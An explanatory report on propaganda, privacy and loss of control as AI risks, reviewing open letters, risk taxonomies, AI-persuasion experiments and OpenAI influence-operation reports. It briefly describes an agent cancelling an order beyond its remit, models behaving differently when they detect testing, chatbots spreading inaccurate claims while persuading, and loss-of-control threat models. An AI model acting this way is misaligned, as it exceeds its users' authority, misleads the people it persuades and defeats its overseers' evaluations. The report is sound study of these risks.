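# Propaganda, privacy violations and loss of human control as risks of advanced AI

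## What are the named risks of advanced AI, and who names them?

In most public debate, advanced artificial intelligence means the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and the more capable systems that companies hope to build next. Critics have named many risks, and three keep recurring: cheaper and more persuasive propaganda, violations of privacy, and systems that act outside human control. A much larger claim is that a machine far more capable than any person could end humanity or permanently disempower it.

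Propaganda and loss of control became widely known as risks of advanced AI through open letters, some with tens of thousands of signatures. Those letters hardly mention privacy, which is listed as a risk mostly because researchers who collect and classify AI risks include it.

### Language models, general-purpose AI and agents

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from examples, not from rules of grammar or facts that engineers write down. Engineers set up a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, and run an enormous quantity of text through it. The network predicts how each passage continues, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths slightly when a prediction is wrong. After enough of this, the network can continue almost any text, including a question that needs an answer. The drawback is that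 nobody can tell what the resulting program contains by reading it, because nobody wrote it line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the inner workings of such models as still poorly understood.

General-purpose AI is the wider category of models and systems that can do many kinds of task. It includes a chatbot that writes code, summarises contracts and answers medical questions, but not a chess program. Bengio and colleagues also include image and video generators, robot controllers and some programs that predict the structure of molecules. They estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that at least 700 million people use one every week. Few firms can therefore make these systems, but many people can use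 them for their own purposes.

An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, with little human direction. A chatbot drafts an email for the user to send, while an agent can log in to the account, send the email, read the reply and book a flight. This is more convenient, but the agent may act on a mistake that a person could have caught by reading a draft.

### The three risks in plain words

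Propaganda here means the use of AI in influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shift what a public believes or does. For example, a contractor who wants a town to vote for a bypass could have a chatbot write three hundred comments in the voices of local parents, shopkeepers and cyclists, then post them under invented names over a fortnight. This tactic predates AI, but producing that many distinct voices used to require paying people to write them.

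A privacy violation occurs when someone uses an AI system to reveal, infer or collect information about a person without their consent, or when the system leaks such information unprompted. For example, a stranger might paste a woman's pseudonymous posts about her allotment, a late frost and the ferry timetable into a chatbot and ask where she lives. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) point out in *The AI Risk Repository* that some writers use "privacy" to mean that a model should not leak sensitive passages from its training data, while others mean freedom from government surveillance. A company could prevent such leaks without doing anything about surveillance.

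People use the phrase "loss of control" for events of very different severity. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to clear out old promotional emails, and the agent also cancels a standing order it found in one of them. That is an unauthorised action, meaning one outside the scope the owner gave, and a phone call to the supplier will probably fix it. Loss of control is the far more serious case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

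### Five public statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They asked whether to let machines flood people's information channels with propaganda and untruth, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

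The letter's footnotes covered a wider range of views than its text. They cited books on superintelligence alongside "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others about the harms of ever larger language models. The paper's writers were unhappy to be cited there. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

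The DAIR Institute (2023), the research group Gebru founded, published their joint reply on 31 March. In it they listed three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers together with "massive data theft", an explosion of synthetic media that endangers the information ecosystem, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called the pause letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary. They also claimed that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. That is too strong, because the first of the letter's four questions was about propaganda, and its signatories asked for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, a proposal endorsed in the reply. The claim is correct about the exploitation of workers and the taking of data, neither of which is mentioned in the letter.

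Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* named only one risk from AI, extinction. Its single sentence declares that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and sets that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, among them the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The statement leaves out propaganda, privacy violations and loss of control because the organisers wanted something short enough that people who worried about the most severe outcome could find out how many others did. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), however, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that people were already grappling with.

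In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI and six of them anonymous, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. To explain why staff who speak up need this protection, they listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality, through manipulation and misinformation, to a loss of control of autonomous systems "potentially resulting in human extinction".

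The most recent of the five, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, dates from 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The preamble lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, threats to national security, and possibly extinction as risks. Propaganda is no longer among them. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names an unusual mix of signatories, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and an adviser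 to the Pope. The institute later counted more than 134,000 signatures.

| Statement | Propaganda | Privacy | Loss of control | Also on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Jobs; replacement by nonhuman minds |
| DAIR Institute, March 2023 | Yes, as synthetic media | In part, as data theft | No; rejected as hypothetical | Exploited workers; concentrated power |
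| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | No | No | No; extinction only, without a cause | Nothing else |
| Hilton and colleagues, June 2024 | Yes, with misinformation | No | Yes | Inequality; extinction |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | No | In part, as civil liberties | Yes | Economic obsolescence; national security; extinction |

None of the five texts uses the word "privacy". This is probably because four of them warn about systems more powerful than today's, and violating privacy doesn't require a more powerful system. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the DAIR reply is entirely about present harms. Its complaint about data is mainly that companies took it and profited from it, and it doesn't mention the exposure of the people described in the data.

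### Two groups of critics

"Critics of AI" therefore covers two groups. One is mainly concerned with harms that existing systems and their owners cause now, and some of its members hold that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. This group includes the DAIR writers and the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. The institute's *Artificial Power* criticizes a misplaced focus on "the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds" and calls for attention to the unaccountable power of firms such as OpenAI. The other group, which includes the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, is mainly concerned with what future systems might do.

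The DAIR Institute and the signatories of the pause letter disagree about who does the harm, as well as about timing. The DAIR Institute insisted that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". On that view, it is a mistake to speak of a machine escaping control at all, because companies build machines and switch them on. The signatories thought that developers could no longer understand, predict or reliably control what they were building. Both can be true of the same event, because a firm can be fully responsible for releasing an agent whose next action it could not have predicted.

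The groups come much closer on remedies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published the week after the extinction statement, lists misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation as further risks. It also takes up two proposals from an open letter by the AI Now Institute, that developers should be legally liable for harm their systems cause and that humans should be able to override harmful decisions. The second would help both a person refused a loan by a biased program and an engineer trying to stop an agent. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute went further in a joint letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice, which asked for three American policies to address present harms and emerging threats together.

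The lists of risks overlap most on propaganda. It appears in both the pause letter and the reply, and both sides treat it as already happening.

### Where two reference works file the risks

Letters are short and written to persuade, so they are a poor guide to the full range of risks. Two longer works are attempts to classify these risks.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They class influence and manipulation as malicious use, along with cyberattacks and weapons, because someone intends the result. Loss of control is classed as a malfunction because the developer does not intend it, and it sits alongside unreliability such as made-up facts and faulty code. Systemic risks result from widespread use across a society and include effects on jobs and on people's capacity to make their own decisions.

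The 2026 edition has no section on privacy because its contributors narrowed it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote explains that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The contributors chose the narrower scope mainly because uncertainty is high and scientific understanding is limited at the frontier, which makes careful analysis especially useful there. It also lets their work complement other efforts, such as a United Nations scientific panel that considers the broader concerns. The section on criminal activity still covers one privacy issue, sexual images of real people made without their consent.

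The second work covers privacy in two places. Slattery and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, compiled existing lists of risks rather than drawing up their own. They found 43 usable frameworks among 17,288 records from a systematic search, and experts recommended another 31. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from those 74 documents. Each risk is classified by its cause (whether a human or an AI system brought it about, on purpose or not, before or after release) and assigned to one of seven domains of harm.

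The second domain, "Privacy and security", covers models that memorise and leak personal data or correctly infer private facts. Surveillance falls under malicious actors and misuse, in a subdomain with disinformation and propaganda, because all three are used there to manipulate political processes, public opinion and behaviour. Humiliating or sexual fakes of individuals are grouped with fraud. Systems that act outside human control belong to the seventh domain, on AI system safety, failures and limitations, which has a subcategory for AI pursuing its own goals. Causes were hard to code because, for 21% of the risks, the original documents either attributed the cause to an interaction between people and machines or left it unclear who was to blame. The two groups of critics disagree over the same question.

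A shared scheme makes it possible to compare the risks people name with events that happened. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) applied the seven domains to the 869 incidents listed in January 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. Disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence made up 7% of the incidents, or about sixty cases, and leaks and other compromises of privacy made up another 7%. Fraud and targeted manipulation made up 15%, more than those two categories combined. AI pursuing its own goals accounted for less than 1%.

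These shares call for some caution. A language model did the sorting, and its labels matched human ones 83% of the time when the researchers tested it. The count also stops well before 2026, so it includes little about newer agents. It depends on what journalists notice, too, and the researchers point out that slow, diffuse harms rarely make the news because their effects are harder to trace. News outlets are more likely to cover a deepfake of a politician than a stranger working out someone's address from her posts, so the 7% figure may considerably understate privacy violations.

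### Four grades of evidence

Much of the disagreement about these risks comes from people treating different kinds of evidence as if they were the same. It helps to distinguish four grades of evidence.

The lowest level of evidence is argument, which means reasoning from how machines, markets or people work to what will probably follow. In the Center for AI Safety newsletter, for example, Hendrycks argues that natural selection operates wherever there is variation, inheritance and greater success for the fittest variants. He reasons that competing AI products meet all three conditions, so systems that gain influence at people's expense will tend to spread. Readers can examine each premise, but nobody has observed the conclusion.

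The next stronger kind of evidence is the laboratory experiment, in which researchers control the conditions and measure a result. Such experiments support the finding, reported by Bengio and colleagues, that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. But the effect may not hold outside the laboratory, because study participants are required to read the message, while a voter can scroll past it. Tests on AI systems themselves are also limited because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring result may show only how a model behaves when tested.

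A documented incident is an event that someone has recorded and others can check. For example, in early June 2023 hackers broadcast an AI-generated video of Vladimir Putin on television stations in border regions of Ukraine and Russia, in which he appeared to declare full mobilisation. One incident is enough to show that such broadcasts can happen, but not how often they happen or whether any viewer believed the video.

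The hardest evidence to obtain is a measured effect on a population, which requires researchers to compare large numbers of people, places or periods and attribute a difference to AI. Employment is one of the few areas where researchers have made an early attempt. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the data then available, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. The equivalent for propaganda would be a shift in votes or opinions that researchers could trace to AI-made material, and for privacy perhaps a rise in stalking or identity theft that they could trace to AI.

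This ranking orders evidence by how well it can establish that a harm is happening now, and does not rank the harms themselves. Extinction will always rank low, because no one could measure its effect on a population and then act on the result. The whole field faces a milder form of this problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Governments may entrench ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

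AI companies already hold some of the missing evidence. Hilton and colleagues, who had inside experience of the companies, wrote in 2024 that these firms had substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked and how likely various harms were. The firms had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else.

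## How persuasive is AI compared with people?

The two groups of critics agree most about propaganda, and experiments can test part of that risk by measuring how far a chatbot moves someone's opinion and whether a skilled person would have moved it further. In the largest recent comparison with experts, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers in written conversation, probably because they could fit far more information into each message. Within a year, their lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

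### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support a tax on sugary drinks. They recruit volunteers online, ask them to rate their agreement with the tax from 0 to 100, and randomly split them into two groups. The first group chats with an AI instructed to argue for the tax. The second, the control group, chats with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as gardening. Afterwards everyone rates the tax again. If average agreement rises from 40 to 52 in the first group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the persuasion effect is the difference between the two increases, or 10 points.

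People often answer a question slightly differently the second time, even if nothing has persuaded them, and the control group shows how large that drift is. Because people are assigned at random, the two groups are alike on average, so any difference in how much their answers change comes from the conversation or from chance. An effect of 10 points is an average. Everyone may have come to support the tax slightly more, or a few people may have changed sides completely, so the effect does not mean that 10% of people would vote differently.

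The researchers also preregistered the main experiments below, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected any data. This makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

### Early comparisons

A few years ago, AI had no general advantage over human persuaders. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises work by Huang and Wang, who pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour about equally well, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

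Other researchers tested political texts. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, an experiment with 8,221 people, compared articles from real covert propaganda campaigns with articles on the same themes by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The GPT-3 articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 4,829 people and found that AI-written messages changed readers' attitudes even on polarised policies such as a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons.

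Based on evidence like this, *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concluded that language models mattered mainly because they could quickly and cheaply produce content about as persuasive as people's. That conclusion was reasonable at the time, but it is now out of date for conversations, as opposed to single messages.

### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Across the experiments, 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion in 18,978 conversations.

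In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions and then had a written conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers instructed them to argue by providing information.

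The team tried hard to find people who could out-persuade the AI models. They held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

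| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Their own effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. (The table understates how much the gap closed, because its last row uses only the AI results from the coached debaters' own experiment. Measured in the same way, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.)

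The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, in case a few were much more persuasive than the average. The best, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who began opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

### Why the AI won

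The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test whether this mattered, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and delayed their replies by about as long as the debaters took. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The slower AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer find a clear difference between humans and AI. The coached debaters' results also fit this pattern, which would predict only a small gain because they added fewer than two claims per conversation.

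This is good evidence that the quantity of information matters, although holding an AI to human speed also made participants enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell further. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why more information is more persuasive. Every claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a given person cares about, or people may simply take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility is the most worrying, because a long list would then work just as well for a bad case.

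In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

### Size, training and personal data

The idea that information drives persuasion came from an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly assigned the models different persuasive strategies. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques well regarded by campaigners, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral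 values, did worse than the plain instruction.

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model was associated with a rise of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. Later training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because the company had refined them differently.

The researchers also trained for persuasion directly. They built a second model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, had the chatbot draft at least twelve replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist may therefore not need the most advanced systems, and the safeguards a large company builds into its chatbot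 won't stop someone who trains a small model themselves.

Tailoring messages with personal data made AI little more persuasive. Many people fear that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter, a fear that goes back to Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested data from 50 million Facebook users to target political advertising. In the 2025 study, the researchers gave the AI each participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also used details such as age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.43 points of persuasion on average, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

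*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting and cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. The 2025 result is also narrow. Even the chatbot without personal data could adapt to what each person typed, which a leaflet can't do. And the experiment did not test whether personal data helps a campaign decide whom to contact, which may be its more valuable use.

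### Persuasiveness and accuracy

If people respond to the number of claims, it matters whether the claims are true. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

Accuracy fell in the conditions where persuasion rose. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue using facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and the views of those who initially disagreed by 26.5. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

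False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a computational social scientist who worked on the study, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He suspects that a model that has to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making things up.

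But false claims don't seem to hurt the persuader either. In the 2026 comparison with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion. Participants were also about as likely to feel that their partner had lied whether few or many of the partner's claims were false. Audiences therefore give campaigners little reason to check their facts.

### Donations and petitions

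People can move a slider on a screen without giving anything up, so the fourth of the 2026 experiments tested whether persuasion affects what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for Save the Children, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, but most of the difference came from donors giving more. The sums are tiny, and the canvassers had to type every message on a platform that blocked pasting, so the result doesn't establish that AI would raise more than they would on a doorstep. But the donations were real money, and the canvassers' firm had raised funds for this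 charity for seven years.

The results are somewhat different for political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

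Different methods worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the weakest of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still added 16.2 percentage points. The strategy that produced the most signatures combined the other seven. The researchers' explanation is that opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. So the information explanation holds for changing minds but probably not for getting sympathisers to act, which may matter more to a propagandist who wants to gather a crowd.

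### Voters in real election campaigns

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) used the same method in three national elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Shortly before each vote, they randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates, and asked them to rate their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale.

In the United States in 2024, 2,306 participants talked to one of two opposing chatbots, and the two groups ended up 2.9 points apart. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the gap was about 10 points. These gaps are not comparable with the effects above, because the AI pushed the two groups in opposite directions. If both chatbots pushed equally hard, each moved people by about half the gap. When the researchers barred the chatbots from using facts, the gap shrank to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland,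 which again suggests that information made the chatbots persuasive. Removing personal tailoring in Poland had no clear effect.

A further experiment, on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, produced much larger changes. Among 193 people without strong views, those whose chatbot argued for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more favourable to the proposal than those whose chatbot argued for a no vote. The most likely reason is that most Americans had made up their minds about Donald Trump long before, while few had thought much about psychedelics. Propaganda about an obscure local question may therefore shift opinions more than propaganda about a presidential race.

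It is disputed whether chatbots are more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. But that comparison is between separate experiments with different participants. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a more direct test, which randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds and found practically no difference between the two. The chatbot ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, so the result may not hold today. It does suggest that a short professional video, which also takes much less time, is harder for a chatbot to beat than a stranger typing messages.

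In all three countries, campaign chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told both to stick to facts.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues reported that about a third of the change in the American experiment lasted a month or more, based on comparing each person's later change with the same person's immediate change. The evidence was weaker when they directly compared people who had talked to opposing chatbots, because most of the differences at follow-up were too small to distinguish from chance.

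The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with experts. The researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, and 2,782 gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, when participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had any remaining effect.

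The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and the remaining effect is small, with a true value that could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Still, its persistence is evidence against the suspicion that participants in these experiments only tell researchers what they want to hear, because people are unlikely to keep that up for ten months. The decay means that a single propaganda conversation in spring would do little to influence a vote in autumn. The effect of talking to the same chatbot every week is unknown.

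### Persuasion, manipulation and conspiracy beliefs

Persuasion in the ordinary sense gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves, as when a doctor explains the risks of smoking. Manipulation gets around their judgement, for instance by deceiving them, frightening them or exploiting a weakness they don't know they have. A salesman who invents a rival buyer to hurry a customer is manipulating her.

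The chatbots in these experiments mostly persuaded people by politely offering evidence, but participants could not tell false claims from true ones, so some changed their minds because of claims that were untrue. The AI's long, instant replies may also have left people less time to think of objections. Rand adds, in Waldron's report, that even an argument made of accurate claims can mislead by what it omits. A chatbot can thus manipulate people without psychological tricks if whoever runs it doesn't care whether its claims are true. Other kinds of manipulation have been studied less. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, most earlier work covers arguments about public policy with Western participants.

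AI's persuasiveness can also do good. Waldron describes an experiment by Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which arguments from AI chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect came from the arguments rather than from a special trust in machines. The result is encouraging because people often assume that evidence can't change conspiracy believers' minds. A chatbot can address the particular points that a believer finds convincing, at length and in detail.

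*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Language models have also talked people into conspiracy theories, according to newer work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. Whether persuasive AI leaves the public better informed depends on who instructs it and on what people would otherwise have read, since much ordinary political advertising is also selective or misleading.

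### From the experiments to propaganda

The experiments show that AI can change the opinions of people who talk to it, but propaganda has to reach people first. The researchers paid participants to discuss politics with a stranger for up to 15 minutes. Few people would do this unpaid, and those who would are probably more interested in politics than most. If a campaign persuaded one voter in a hundred to have such a conversation, and the effect was 12.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would shift by about 0.13 points. Some months later, the shift would be about 0.02 points.

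Much propaganda consists of posts and articles, which take less effort to engage with than conversations but also persuade less. In the 2025 study, conversations were between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. That still implies an effect of about 7 points for the message, but the researchers had again paid people to read it. Competing messages would weaken the effect further. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that voters outside the laboratory hear many conflicting arguments.

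All of these experiments used text. People might be more persuasive by voice or face to face, or with someone who knows them, because people trust a friend's recommendation more than one from a chatbot or a debater they don't know.

Some of the differences favour the propagandist. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas a covert operation would hide this. An AI can also hold thousands of conversations at once and return to the same person month after month, which no team of canvassers could do. In a close election, changing a small number of votes can be enough to change the result.

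The effects of persuasive AI also depend on who has access to it. If it is cheap and open to everyone, a village group fighting a quarry can use AI as persuasive as the quarry company's. If a few firms supply the best systems, those firms can decide which positions their models will produce arguments for. Hackenburg and colleagues take both possibilities seriously, but their experiments can't show which is more likely.

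They also can't show how propagandists use the technology. One early case suggests that AI appeals to propagandists mainly because it lets them publish more. *Generative propaganda* found that a website with ties to Russia published more disinformation after adopting AI, while its articles stayed about as persuasive as before.

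## Has AI propaganda changed opinion outside experiments?

There is still no clear case of AI-made propaganda changing the opinions or votes of a large population. Propagandists use AI to publish more, as the Russian-linked website did, but they still struggle to get people to look at what they publish.

### Which steps AI makes cheaper

The contractor who wants a town to vote for a bypass has to write comments, translate some if the town has more than one language, invent people to post them, answer replies, choose whom to target, and get the comments in front of those people.

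AI has probably reduced propagandists' costs most in writing and translation. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that several influence operations had used its models, and its investigator Ben Nimmo named greater volume and better translation as the benefits (Michigan Public, 2024). Cheap writing also helps propagandists get around moderation, because they can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get past a platform's rules. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer turned whistleblower, describes this tactic in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

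AI has also made it easier to invent people and write their replies. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to cheer on an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to accounts automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. Much of the effort it saved them was in ordinary office tasks, such as extracting usernames, formatting worksheets and polishing their work reports.

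Targeting has changed less, because advertising platforms already sold it. Criminals in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, but they found their victims through ordinary ad keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". Personal data also added little in the persuasion experiments.

AI has helped propagandists least with distribution. Nimmo said that those who can generate content but can't put it in front of people credibly are "going to struggle getting it across". The contractor can generate three hundred comments in a minute, but almost nobody will read them if he posts them from accounts without followers.

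### How far known operations reached

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels and measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts and platforms where it started. None of the operations in its May 2024 report rated above the second level, according to The Decoder. A later operation that OpenAI called "Tech and Tariffs", whose posts included a cartoon of the Philippine president taking drugs, got the lowest rating because it was active on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further.

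OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The same tools produced both, so the use of AI can't explain the difference. OpenAI concluded that the main cause was probably the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

The same report describes an operation with far more resources. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked the model to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. Their tactics included forging documents, impersonating American officials and filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts removed. AI was one tool among dozens, and it had not replaced the staff. The user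 also asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

Propagandists sometimes fill a website by copying articles, which takes even less effort than generating them with AI. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's site and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

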